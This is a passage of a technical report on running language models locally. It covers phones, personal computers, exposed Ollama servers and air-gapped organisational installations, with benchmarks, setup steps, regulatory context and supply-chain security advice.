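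LEVER uses speculative decoding to read the large model less often. A small draft model stays in memory and proposes several continuations, arranged as a branching tree. The phone then reads the large model from flash once and checks the whole tree. A graphics card can check extra guesses with almost no added time, but a phone can't. Checking a tree of 16 guesses took about 0.8 seconds, and checking one of 32 took about 1.25 seconds. LEVER therefore estimates how likely each guess is to be right and how much time it would add, and stops adding guesses when the likely benefit no longer justifies the extra time.

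Across three phones, four models and four sets of tasks, LEVER generated text 2.9 times as fast as a method that reads the large model for every token, and 1.5 times as fast as ordinary speculative decoding. An 8B model on the OnePlus 12 still generated only about two or three tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. A phone has to avoid reading most of a large model to run it from flash at a comfortable speed.

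### Apple's Core and Core Advanced

Apple did this with one of the five models it announced in June 2026 and released that autumn with iOS 27. It built this third generation of its models in collaboration with Google. Three of them run on servers and two on the user's device. The smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core, is a dense model with 3 billion weights. The larger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Both have closed weights.

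Core Advanced is a mixture-of-experts model, and the phone keeps its full set of weights in flash. In an ordinary model of this type, the router picks new experts for every token. Flash is too slow to load experts that often, so Core Advanced keeps the same experts for many tokens in a row.

When a request arrives, a small part of the model that is always in memory processes the prompt and selects a set of experts. The phone copies these from flash into memory, where they join the "shared experts" that the model uses for every request. Together they work like an ordinary dense model and generate the next part of the answer. The model then selects experts again, and the phone loads only those that aren't already in memory. Apple sets the number of active weights for each feature in advance, such as 1 billion for speech features.

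Apple doesn't say how often the model picks new experts. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, the engineer Simon (2026) estimated the interval at about 32 tokens by watching which parts of the file his Mac read from disk. At two bits each, 4 billion weights take about 1 GB, which a phone needs roughly 0.2 seconds to read from flash. Reading them for every token would limit the phone to about five tokens per second, while reading them once every 32 tokens would add only about 6 milliseconds per token. The actual delay should be shorter because many of the experts stay in memory. The drawback is that the experts have to suit a whole passage instead of a single token.

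Apple's published tests compare its models only with its own earlier ones, not with open-weight models. Human graders preferred Core's answers on 46% of text prompts and the 2025 model's on 23%, with no preference on the rest. For Core Advanced, Apple published results only for speech, not text. Graders preferred its dictation to the old system's by 45% to 18%.

### Measuring Core Advanced from outside

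Simon tested Core Advanced against open-weight models on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he relied on what macOS reports about any program, including how much memory it uses, how much power it draws and which parts of files it reads.

The experts are stored in a 4.95 GB file, which is about two bits for each of the 20 billion weights. Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model and its safety filters together held about 2.1 GB of memory, while a comparable open-weight model, loaded in the usual way, held about 16 GB. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the best open-weight model in the test. It ran on the Neural Engine, Apple's neural accelerator, and left the graphics processor idle. The slow, energy-intensive text generation that Cai and colleagues found on Qualcomm's accelerators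 is therefore probably not inherent to this kind of chip. Apple designs the chip, the model and the software to work together.

Core Advanced came last of the four models on those mathematics problems. Twenty problems are too few for a reliable ranking, but according to Simon, Apple's own guide tells developers to avoid using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning. The guide recommends it for summarising, classifying and refining text, picking out names and other details, creative writing and game dialogue. In a training session, Apple also told developers not to rely on the model for facts, because it may make them up.

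Simon points out that users can't keep a particular version of Core Advanced or fine-tune it, as they could with an open-weight model. Apple used to let developers attach small trained add-ons, called adapters, to its on-device model, but ended this with the 2026 systems. It still uses adapters for its own features.

### Which devices run which model

MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) reports that Core Advanced needs at least 12 GB of memory, which excludes the standard iPhone 17. The table combines device lists that Apple staff posted in two threads on the company's developer forum, *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware* and *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17*. A developer in the second thread gave the context lengths.

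| | Core | Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 billion, all active | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active |
| iPhones | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and the 16 and later, apart from those in the next column | Air, 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max |
| Other devices | Other devices that support Apple Intelligence | iPads (M4 or later) and Macs (M3 or later) with at least 12 GB; Vision Pro (M5) |
| Context length | About 4,000 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |

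The difference is small for most owners so far. TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* notes that Apple has named only two features that need the larger model: Siri's more expressive voices and better dictation.

App developers may notice the difference more. The developer who reported the context lengths had built an app in which the model calls a tool, checks the result and returns a structured answer. He ran the same 50 cases on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max, using a test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 17 Pro Max, with Core Advanced, completed 49 cases and made 67 tool calls. The iPhone 16, with Core, completed 30 and made 222. In some of the failed cases, Core kept calling the tool until the conversation no longer fitted in its context. Core Advanced's context is about twice as long, which may explain part of the gap, but it also needed far fewer calls. An Apple employee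 replied that the two models handle the same task quite differently and advised writing a separate prompt for each. The test covered only one app and one set of cases, but it shows that an app can get very different results on two phones with the same operating system.

### Gemini Nano, Gemma and models inside apps

Google's closed counterpart is Gemini Nano, which runs on some Android phones. Android keeps a single copy in a system service called AICore, and apps send their requests to it. In 2025, Huang and colleagues listed Gemini Nano as having 2 billion weights, somewhat fewer than Apple's Core.

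Google also publishes open-weight models for phones under the name Gemma. Gemma 3n, released in mid-2025, used the same architecture as the Gemini Nano of that period. It came in two sizes, with about 5 and 8 billion weights, but these needed only as much fast memory as ordinary models with 2 and 4 billion. Most of the remaining weights were in tables of numbers for individual tokens, which the phone could keep in slower memory and look up as needed. Google trains Gemma and Gemini Nano separately, so they aren't identical, but a developer who wants a model of this kind that Google can't change or withdraw can use Gemma.

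Apple and Google can store one large model and share it among all apps. An app that brings its own model has much less memory to work with, and its model needs a separate download and a separate share of the phone's memory. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* argues that this makes models with several billion weights impractical for most apps.

Alibaba runs some of China's largest shopping apps. Its *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) limits a language model in such an app to 300 MB of memory at peak and sets a target of about 200 tokens per second. Alibaba's engineers tried sizes from about 50 million to 1.3 billion weights on an iPad Pro and found that the largest model that met both requirements had about 300 million. They trained a model of that size on 4.1 trillion tokens and released its weights. At four bits, it takes up 173 MB, less than many apps, and writes up to 466 tokens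 per second on the iPad.

The engineers rejected a mixture-of-experts design because the unused experts would still take up memory. Apple could choose differently because it controls the whole device and could design its model around the phone's flash storage. One of the uses Alibaba suggests for MNN-Pocket, which is not a general assistant, is extracting opinions from product reviews. The report names Gemma, Qwen and two other Chinese model families that also offer models with 0.3 to 0.6 billion weights.

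People can still run larger open-weight models by installing a chat app and downloading a model. Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation explains how developers can convert an open-weight model and use it through the same programming interface as Apple's own.

### What works in flight mode

The three server models in Apple's 2026 generation handle work too demanding for the phone. They run on what Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that users' data is never stored there or shared with anyone, including Apple. The most capable of the three runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. This report counts all three as hosted models, however private they are.

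For Apple's own features, the system decides whether to send a request to a server. Developers at other companies have to choose the server model explicitly, according to Simon, so they can make sure prompts stay on the phone. Apple advises developers to use a server when a task needs more reasoning or a longer context.

Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page states that apps built on the on-device model work without an internet connection. An app can summarise a note or sort messages on a plane, for example. The new dictation and Siri voices use Core Advanced, so their model is also on the phone. Image Playground, Apple's app for making pictures, relies on a server model and can't generate images offline. Apple's most advanced photo editing, complex reasoning, and tasks in which the model carries out many steps with different tools also need a server model. Features that need fresh information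 can also fail offline. In flight mode, a phone can understand a spoken question about tomorrow's weather, but it can't look up the forecast.

Whether a feature works offline can depend on the phone. Gadget Hacks' *Apple Intelligence iPhone 17 Pro Requirement Splits iOS 27 AI Tiers* reports that phones without Core Advanced can still use many of the same features through Apple's servers, though more slowly. If so, a feature that works offline on an iPhone 17 Pro may stop working in flight mode on a standard iPhone 17, and an owner can only be sure by trying it.

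### Safety filters without a network

Apple runs safety classifiers on the device, much as hosted services run them on their servers. On his Mac, Simon found a separate process that held two safety models with about 300 million weights each. One appears to check text and the other images, though he inferred this from their names. The system log also contained references to a list of forbidden output tokens and a set of checks on the finished answer. The safety process held 0.7 GiB, which was about a third of the memory Apple's system was using and more than twice what Alibaba allows for an entire model in an app.

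Apple sorts sensitive content into categories that its models should handle with care, and it uses filters designed for particular languages. Its testers try to provoke bad answers, and native speakers refine the tests.

These filters make mistakes, as hosted ones do. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer using iOS 27 complained that the filter had blocked a harmless name from a sports app. Apple offers a more permissive setting for apps that have to process sensitive text, but it worked only for plain text, not for the structured answers his app needed. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer said that developers may turn the filters off only in certain cases, and that the model may still refuse because of its training. She also asked developers to send in harmless prompts that the filter had blocked. A hosted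 provider could find many of these in its own records, but Apple doesn't receive the prompts people type into its on-device model.

For the same reason, Apple, unlike a hosted provider, can't look for suspicious patterns across a user's offline requests. It can only check each request individually. But the check works in flight mode, and ordinary users can't easily remove it, because Apple controls the operating system and apps can reach the model only through that system. Simon suggests that keeping the filters separate lets Apple update them without changing the main model. A phone that stays offline would keep the old filters.

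Apple's filters apply only to Apple's own model. A chat app that uses its own software to run a downloaded open-weight model doesn't go through them, even on the same phone.

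## Local models on personal computers

The owner of a personal computer chooses both the model and the software that runs it, whereas on a phone Apple or Google usually makes those choices. The owner also decides whether other machines can reach the model, and thousands of owners have made theirs accessible from the internet, probably without meaning to.

### From download to first answer

Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, describes a typical set-up on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. He starts at Hugging Face, where each model has a page with its files and licence. Qwen publishes its original models there, and other people upload compressed copies. Migdał picked an eight-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B made by Unsloth. A 24 GB graphics card would need a copy with about four bits per weight.

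Migdał then uses llama.cpp as the engine, the program that loads the file and does the calculations. One command downloads the model, puts all its layers on the graphics processor, sets a context length of 65,536 tokens and starts a server, which here is a program that answers requests from other programs on the same computer. The server's address is 127.0.0.1:8080. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so a message to that address never leaves the machine.

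Opening the address in a browser brings up a chat window. Migdał also added a few lines to the settings of OpenCode, a coding agent, to make it use the same server. A coding agent sends the model a task and a list of tools. It then carries out the actions the model writes, such as editing a file or running a command, and sends back the results, repeating this until the model stops. llama.cpp's server accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a tool built for hosted models often needs only a new address. Where the settings required an account key, Migdał typed "local".

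People who don't like typing commands can use LM Studio, a desktop application with a search page, download button and chat window. Willison (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B in it on a MacBook Pro and on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Ollama does use typed commands, but a short one is enough to download a model from its library and run it. On a Mac, some programs can use MLX, Apple's software for running a model's calculations, instead of llama.cpp. In Migdał's test, MLX was slightly slower, at 17 tokens per second compared with 18, but used 28 GB of memory instead of 41.

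| Layer | What it does | When it uses the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, such as Hugging Face | Stores the files | During the download |
| Engine, such as llama.cpp or MLX | Runs the model | Not at all, once the file is on the disk |
| Manager, such as Ollama or LM Studio | Finds, downloads and loads models | For downloads, updates and any hosted models it offers |
| Chat window or coding agent | Sends prompts and carries out tool calls | For web searches, code libraries and updates |

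The owner can cut each of these connections. She can copy the model from a USB stick and give llama.cpp the file's location instead of a download address. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that setting OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1 turns off Ollama's hosted models. Coding agents are harder to isolate, because programming relies on the internet. Migdał ran a model locally and asked it for a game built with pnpm, a tool that normally downloads code libraries, so the job probably still needed a connection. Unplugging the network cable is the simplest way to test whether a setup works offline.

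### Three kinds of machine

People run models at home on three kinds of computer, which differ mainly in the amount and speed of their memory. PCs with a gaming graphics card have fast graphics memory but not much of it. PCs with a workstation graphics card are similar but often have more. In Macs and many new mini PCs, the main and graphics processors share one large pool of memory, which is usually slower than a graphics card's.

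The table compares machines running four-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B for a single user. The RTX 3090 result comes from Bartlett, the Mac result from the TerminalBytes blogger, and the other two from StorageReview, a hardware-testing site. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects StorageReview's results.

| Machine | Class | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
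| PC with an RTX 3090 | Gaming card | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | Card alone: $1,499 at launch in 2020 | 42 |
| Corsair V20C with an Intel Arc Pro B70 | Workstation card | 32 GB | 608 GB/s | $4,000 (card alone: $949 at launch) | 19.8 |
| Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra | Shared memory | 96 GB or more | 819 GB/s | From $3,999 at launch | 14 |
| Dell mini PC with Nvidia's GB10 | Shared memory | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | Under $6,000 | 11.0 |

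The RTX 3090, a six-year-old gaming card, is easily the fastest. Bandwidth explains most of its lead over the Dell, but not its lead over the Mac or the Corsair. With a 17.1 GB file, the RTX 3090 reached about three quarters of the speed its bandwidth allows. The Corsair reached just over half of its limit and the Mac less than a third. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* also points to software as a cause. The site ran the model on a gaming card with 32 GB of memory and 1.8 TB per second of bandwidth, a DGX Spark, a Mac Studio and an AMD mini PC, and concluded that plenty of memory can't make up for a poor inference engine. It also warned that a test with an empty context shows little about performance in real work.

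StorageReview ran llama.cpp on every machine, but with different operating systems and graphics software, so small differences in speed between them mean little. The fairest comparison is in its Corsair review, where both machines processed prompts of 8,192 tokens. The Corsair generated 19.8 tokens per second, and a Dell with a GB10 chip generated 11.2.

A small firm whose staff share one computer might prefer a different machine. When StorageReview sent eight requests at once, the Asus and MSI mini PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip each generated about 40 tokens per second in total, while the Corsair and the Dell each generated about 35. At those rates, each of eight users would get four or five tokens per second, which is roughly reading speed and far too slow for a coding agent.

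Manufacturers' advertised speeds need careful interpretation. AMD advertises up to 24.5 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on a shared-memory chip and 51.8 on a workstation card. With a 17.1 GB model file, their memory bandwidths of 256 and 640 GB per second would allow only about 15 and 37 tokens per second if tokens were generated one at a time. AMD must therefore have used a smaller file or speculative decoding. Qwen's recent models have a built-in draft mechanism for speculative decoding, which raised Migdał's speed from 18 to 32 tokens per second.

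The best data for comparing all three classes with the same software come from LMSYS (2025), a research group that ran several models in Ollama on each machine. Dilmegani lists the results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, in *DGX Spark alternatives*. A Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip generated 47 tokens per second, a DGX Spark 61, an RTX 5090 gaming card 205 and an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card 215. The last two have the same bandwidth, but the workstation card launched at more than four times the price, mainly because buyers are paying for 96 GB of memory instead of 32. Popular AI considers 24 GB workable for Qwen3.8-27B and 32 GB comfortable. An eight-bit copy can run with 48 GB, and the uncompressed model with 72 GB.

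Shared memory is better suited to large mixture-of-experts models, which take up a lot of memory but use only a small share of their weights for each token. Qwen3.8 Flash-Next has 180 billion weights, of which 6 billion are active. At four bits it takes about 110 GB, more than any gaming card holds. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* lists 69 tokens per second on an AMD mini PC with 128 GB of memory.

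These machines can be slow to start answering, however. In Signal65's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*, AMD's machine processed prompts at 274 tokens per second with Qwen3.6-27B, and Nvidia's DGX Spark at 806. At those rates, a 32,000-token prompt would take about two minutes on AMD's machine and 40 seconds on Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review* reports waits of two to four minutes with the longest prompts.

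People with less money buy used parts. Downing (2026), in *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6*, describes a hobbyist's $1,042 machine, built around three old data-centre cards, that runs a 35B mixture-of-experts model at about 100 tokens per second. A $5,399 Mac Studio was slightly faster with short texts and slower beyond about 64,000 tokens. Newer models can also suit old hardware. Qwen 4 35B-A3B, released on 3 December 2026, includes an 11.5 GB lookup table that can stay in ordinary memory or on the disk. According to InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, the model generates 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 and 34 on a 12 GB RTX 3060. Forcing the table onto the graphics card makes the model 60 times slower.

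### What it is like to rely on one

Alex Ellis, who runs a small company that makes software for servers, bought an RTX PRO 6000 and ran Qwen models on it alongside Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which do most of his work. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (June 2026), Ellis reports that the card paid for itself within two or three months and is still useful to the business.

If Ellis paid the launch price of more than $8,000, the card must have saved or earned him at least $2,700 a month to pay for itself that quickly. Replacing one subscription would not save that much, since the best coding plans cost about $200 a month, a price he thinks is subsidised. The savings come when a company would otherwise pay for each token to run models in loops or inside its own products. Ellis mentions that Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month per developer for each tool. He also has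 customers who are strict about where their data goes, which gives him a reason to use local models whatever they cost.

Even so, Ellis can't leave the model to work unsupervised. It gets stuck in endless loops, which he calls its worst trait, and it invents facts. Both problems are most noticeable when he compresses the model enough to fit on a consumer graphics card. He also doubts that benchmark scores predict how well it will do on his code. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. But the test uses Python projects, and most of their code does one thing at a time. Ellis writes Go systems in which many processes run at once and a change in one place can break a distant part of the system.

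Migdał wrote about the same model 12 days later and was far happier with it. Earlier local models had disappointed him, but he was "in awe" of this one. It built a working minesweeper game with hexagonal cells from a single prompt. The faster mixture-of-experts version also built the game but ignored part of his instructions. The 27B model made an attractive web page in a few minutes from a friend's short prompt about a candle shop, though Migdał admits the page would be unremarkable for a frontier model. His main complaint was that the laptop became painfully hot on his knees.

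The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Migdał and Ellis used the model under different conditions. Migdał gave it small new projects and looked at each result himself. Ellis used it for months in a business with large existing programs, where mistakes are harder to spot and do more damage. Migdał also ran an eight-bit copy, which avoided the heavier compression that Ellis found made the results worse. Both accounts are based on personal experience, and neither programmer counted how often the model failed on a fixed set of tasks.

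Other users also give local models small, routine tasks. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote llama.cpp, used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks to help maintain that project. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls the tasks small and mundane, and he runs his coding agent with an "offline" option. The TerminalBytes blogger has Qwen3.8-27B summarise news feeds each morning and rename scanned documents. It is the first local model he has trusted with such chores unsupervised, though he had used it for only ten days. In *Safe at Home* (2026), the security specialist Binnie gives a less common reason for building an air-gapped system: he can study attacks on language models without breaking a hosted provider's terms.

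A user in the Hacker News discussion *Has anyone replaced Claude/GPT with a local model for daily coding?* had the same trouble with loops as Ellis. The local model also often made mistakes when editing a file, then reread everything instead of trying again. The user compares the model to a junior programmer who needs guidance, and guesses that it makes work five times as fast, compared with 15 times for Claude Opus.

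### Thousands of versions of one model

Licences such as Qwen3.8-27B's Apache 2.0 allow people to change a model and publish the result. Compression is the most common change. Fine-tuning is more ambitious, but it takes fewer resources than people might expect. Many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, or 25 million numbers, the software trains one table of 5,000 by 16 and another of 16 by 5,000, which together hold 160,000 numbers. Multiplying the two gives a correction for every weight in the original table. People can publish the small tables separately or add the correction to the original weights and publish a complete model.

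People also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions, which requires no training. Some people remove a model's tendency to refuse requests.

A model's file name often shows how someone modified it. *llmfit benchmarks*, a collection of speed tests on Hugging Face, includes a model called Qwen3.5-9B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF. Judging by the name, its maker trained a small Qwen model on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and converted it for llama.cpp. The same person made Qwopus3.5-27B-v3 by modifying a copy of a Qwen model that Unsloth had uploaded.

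Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, sells an agent that runs on the customer's machine. Its menu offers "Qwen 3.8 27B", but the blogger ivanusto (2026), in *Day 14｜Qwen3.8-27B 與 Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 加碼實測*, found that Perplexity had trained the weights further. Perplexity's software kept them in an ordinary folder, whose name includes the date 24 August, ten days after Qwen's release. ivanusto was therefore able to load the weights into a separate program and use them without the rest of the product.

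The number of versions grows so fast because people combine these changes. If 100 people each publish a fine-tuned version of a model, and others convert each one to ten compression levels in two file formats, the hub has 2,000 more files. Nobody has to approve these files, and uploaders choose the names, which can be misleading. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found models called gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus on 1,190 home and company servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of those models, so the files are probably small models that someone renamed.

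### Local servers that strangers can use

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and it doesn't require a password. To reach it from a phone or another computer, the owner can change its listening address to 0.0.0.0, which makes it accept requests from every network the machine is on. A home router usually still blocks connections from outside unless the owner has configured it to allow them, but a rented server often has no such barrier.

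It is also easy to open the server to other computers by accident. Many people run Ollama in Docker, which keeps a program and everything it needs in a separate package. Cornelißen notes that the example command in Ollama's own instructions makes the server reachable from outside. ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't block this access because Docker routes traffic around it.

Security companies find these servers by contacting internet addresses and noting which ones respond as Ollama would. For the largest study, *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which scans the internet continuously. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Just over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News's January 2026 report on the study.

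Far fewer of these hosts were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and together accounted for 76% of all observations. Some home connections change address regularly, so the total may also count some computers several times.

Later counts are smaller because they cover a shorter period. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that number for February. Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November, with slightly more in Germany than in China or the United States. The companies scan in different ways, so the figures don't prove that exposure is falling. Censys (2026) reports that exposed AI software of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months. Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (2026) gives the July total as 267,915 servers, but most run other tools, such as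 the automation program n8n, rather than models.

It is unclear how many of the exposed machines are personal computers. LeakIX argues that they are not hobbyists' home machines, but the four hosting companies it names account for only about a third of its total. SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on the networks of telecoms companies, which include home internet providers. Under another classification, 32% of the hosts were on home and telecoms networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies. The researchers couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the hosts.

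The scans also provide rare data on which models people run. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families. Q4_K_M, the four-bit format, was on 48% of hosts, so a flaw in how software handles it could affect many machines. Tool calling was also listed on 48% of hosts, but Ollama lists this ability for any model that supports it, whether or not the owner has connected any tools. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than SentinelLABS suggests that these models can act on other software.

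Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (55%) by checking their lists of installed models, which anyone can read on an open server. On 3,091, somebody had left a marker such as "zzvitals-beacon", apparently to record that the server would obey commands. On 55, the model names contained paths to sensitive files, including password files, which shows that the intruders wanted those files but not that they got them. Strangers can also use the model while the owner pays for the electricity.

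Some of these servers may not run every model locally. Rapid7 found that 79% of the servers listed at least one model hosted by Ollama. If the owner has signed in, a request for that model goes to Ollama's data centre, and a stranger could use the owner's allowance. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many owners were signed in.

None of these scans can detect a computer that still has Ollama's default setting. They show that thousands of local installations are open to anyone on the internet, but not what share of all installations that is.

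## On-premises and air-gapped installations

A bank or ministry that runs its own model has staff to maintain it, unlike most owners of home servers. An on-premises installation runs in the organisation's own building or data centre, often with an internet connection. An air-gapped installation has no such connection, so staff have to carry in every file, including the model, the software that runs it and each later security fix.

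### Why organisations run their own models

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep secret material on networks with no link to the internet, so a program there can't reach a hosted model. Hospitals, banks and law firms usually could use one, but they hold records that would do great damage if they leaked. Every outside company that handles those records needs a contract and a security review, and running a model locally means there is one fewer such company.

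Some organisations also fear losing access to the models they use. The US order that shut off Fable 5 in June showed foreign governments how quickly they might lose a tool they relied on. Chinese models carry a similar risk. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an approach under which China would release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. After a cut-off, an organisation would still have the versions it had already downloaded, but they would gradually become outdated.

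Cost is a weaker reason to buy servers, because a company can rent cheaper models from a hosting firm. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, who compares using frontier models for routine work to chartering a jet to cross the street. That is a good argument for cheaper models, including rented ones.

### Which rules require it

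Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* suggests that using closed models might breach privacy laws in regulated fields such as finance, but most of the relevant laws are less strict than that. All the rules in the table are binding, but only the first requires an isolated network.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it demands | Does it require local hosting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on classified information | Federal agencies and their contractors | Approved, isolated systems and cleared staff | It requires isolation, but a cloud company may run the servers |
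| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Hospitals, insurers and companies that handle records for them | Safeguards for records and a contract with every outside company that handles them | No |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Most organisations that handle personal data about people in the EU | Contracts with outside processors and limits on sending data out of the European Economic Area | No |
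| DORA, which has applied since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | A register of technology suppliers and exit plans for those that support critical functions | No |
| US lawyers' duty of confidentiality | Lawyers, under the rules of each state | Reasonable efforts to keep client information from leaking | No |

An American hospital can send patient records to a hosted model if the provider signs the contract that HIPAA requires, and the large providers offer one. The EU's DORA comes closer to encouraging local hosting, because a bank that uses a hosted model for a critical function has to plan how it would leave the provider. A tested open-weight model on the bank's own servers is a good plan. Laws that restrict where organisations keep data usually require it to stay in a particular country, not on the organisation's premises. China, for example, requires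 operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data inside the country, which they can do in a rented data centre.

Professional guidance also gives organisations a reason to use local models, though it does not require them. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A local model with fixed weights avoids this problem, but so does a hosted service that promises not to train on its customers' text.

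The hospital still has to protect the records after moving a model in-house, and it can no longer rely on a provider's security team to help.

### Carrying the model in

GitLab, whose software stores and reviews code, publishes instructions for running a coding assistant on an isolated network. Its example uses Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion weights. Staff use a machine with internet access to download about 48 GB of weights and three container images, or packaged programs. The largest image, at 9 GiB, contains vLLM, which runs the model. One of the others contains a gateway that passes requests to the model, and the other contains a workspace for the coding agent.

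Staff can then carry the files across on a portable drive. Some sites instead use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. *Air-Gapped Sovereign LLM Ops*, an engineer's account of work for government clients, describes such a transfer. At one gigabit per second, Mistral Small would take about six and a half minutes to cross and Kimi K3 about three and a half hours.

The most common problem is that the model's weights are missing. Microsoft explains that a container image for a language model usually holds only the program, which downloads the weights when it starts. On an isolated network, that download fails. Nvidia's *Air-Gap Deployment* therefore tells administrators to download the weights beforehand and start the program without the account keys that downloading requires.

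Other outside connections are harder to spot. Unless an administrator changes two addresses in GitLab's gateway, it tries to reach the company's customer portal, which adds 20 seconds to every request. Older versions of the agent's workspace also try to download a program from gitlab.com at the start of each job, so staff have to build a new image that includes the program.

### Checking the files

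Before using the files, staff compare each file's hash with the one the publisher lists to check that nobody has altered it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a match means the copy is exact. A digital signature also shows who published the file. Staff should check signatures on the connected machine, because GitLab warns that neither of the two copying tools it recommends transfers them.

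NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, non-binding guidance issued jointly by security agencies from eight countries, points out that a hash cannot reveal changes made to a file before publication, so an exact copy of a bad file still passes the check. It recommends file formats that hold only weights, because others can also contain code that runs when somebody loads the model. It also recommends a registry of the exact versions that staff have tested and approved.

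The software that loads model files can also have flaws. Versions of vLLM before 0.22.0 relied on a type of check that Python skips in its optimised mode. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, anyone who published a malicious model on Hugging Face could run their own code on a server that loaded it in that mode. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a similar flaw. When vLLM loaded certain Nemotron or Kimi models, it ignored an administrator's instruction not to run code supplied with them.

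An air gap doesn't keep such a file out if staff carry it across, but it makes it much harder for an attacker to get stolen data out. These checks also can't reveal hidden behaviour planted in the weights during training.

### Making it useful

Nvidia's instructions include a test for outside dependencies. The administrator prompts the model to say hello, blocks all outgoing traffic, restarts the software and sends the prompt again. If the second request fails, something still depends on an outside connection. GitLab's built-in health check could miss a broken model, because it tests the gateway and the licence but doesn't send the model a prompt.

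Once installed, the model still has no information from the ministry's own documents. The usual remedy is to add a search system that uses a second, smaller model, called an embedding model, to turn each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When somebody asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. Shakudo, which sells software for isolated sites, reminds buyers to bring in the embedding model too. If they later replace it, they have to process every document again, because lists from different models aren't comparable.

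The system can't search the web, so the main model's information about the outside world is limited to its training data. It can still cite internal documents, but users can't use it to check whether a law changed last month unless someone has loaded the new text.

If the index covers every department, a clerk could ask about a personnel file and receive a summary of it. Before passing results to the model, the search software has to remove passages the clerk isn't allowed to open. Telling the model to keep those passages secret is much less reliable. Fine-tuning on the documents makes this filtering impossible, because every user shares the resulting weights. The eight-country guidance warns that people can sometimes extract training data from a model, so weights trained on secret files need the same protection as the files.

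An isolated site can't send its records to an outside monitoring service, so it has to rely on its own records and staff to spot misuse. Precision Federal, a contractor, suggests running two free monitoring programs, Prometheus and Grafana, inside the network. They show whether the server is slow or failing. Logs of what people typed are more sensitive, because they collect questions from every department in one place.

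### Updating and testing

Precision Federal also sets out how to replace a model. Staff scan the new files, sign the whole package, carry it across, check the hashes again and install it on a test machine. They then compare it with the current model, give it to a few users before everyone else, and keep the old version in case they need to go back. The process is sensible but necessarily slow. A site that takes six months to approve a model would still have been approving GLM-5, released in February 2026, when GLM-5.3 appeared in August.

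Late security fixes are a more serious problem than late models. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a flaw in vLLM: when affected versions received a damaged image, the server returned an error message that revealed a location in its memory. Operating systems randomize these locations so that attackers have to guess them, and the leak cut the number of guesses from four billion to about eight. An attacker could then use a second flaw, in the software that reads images, to run code on the server. On an isolated network, the attacker would have to be inside already, so the remaining risk includes dishonest employees.

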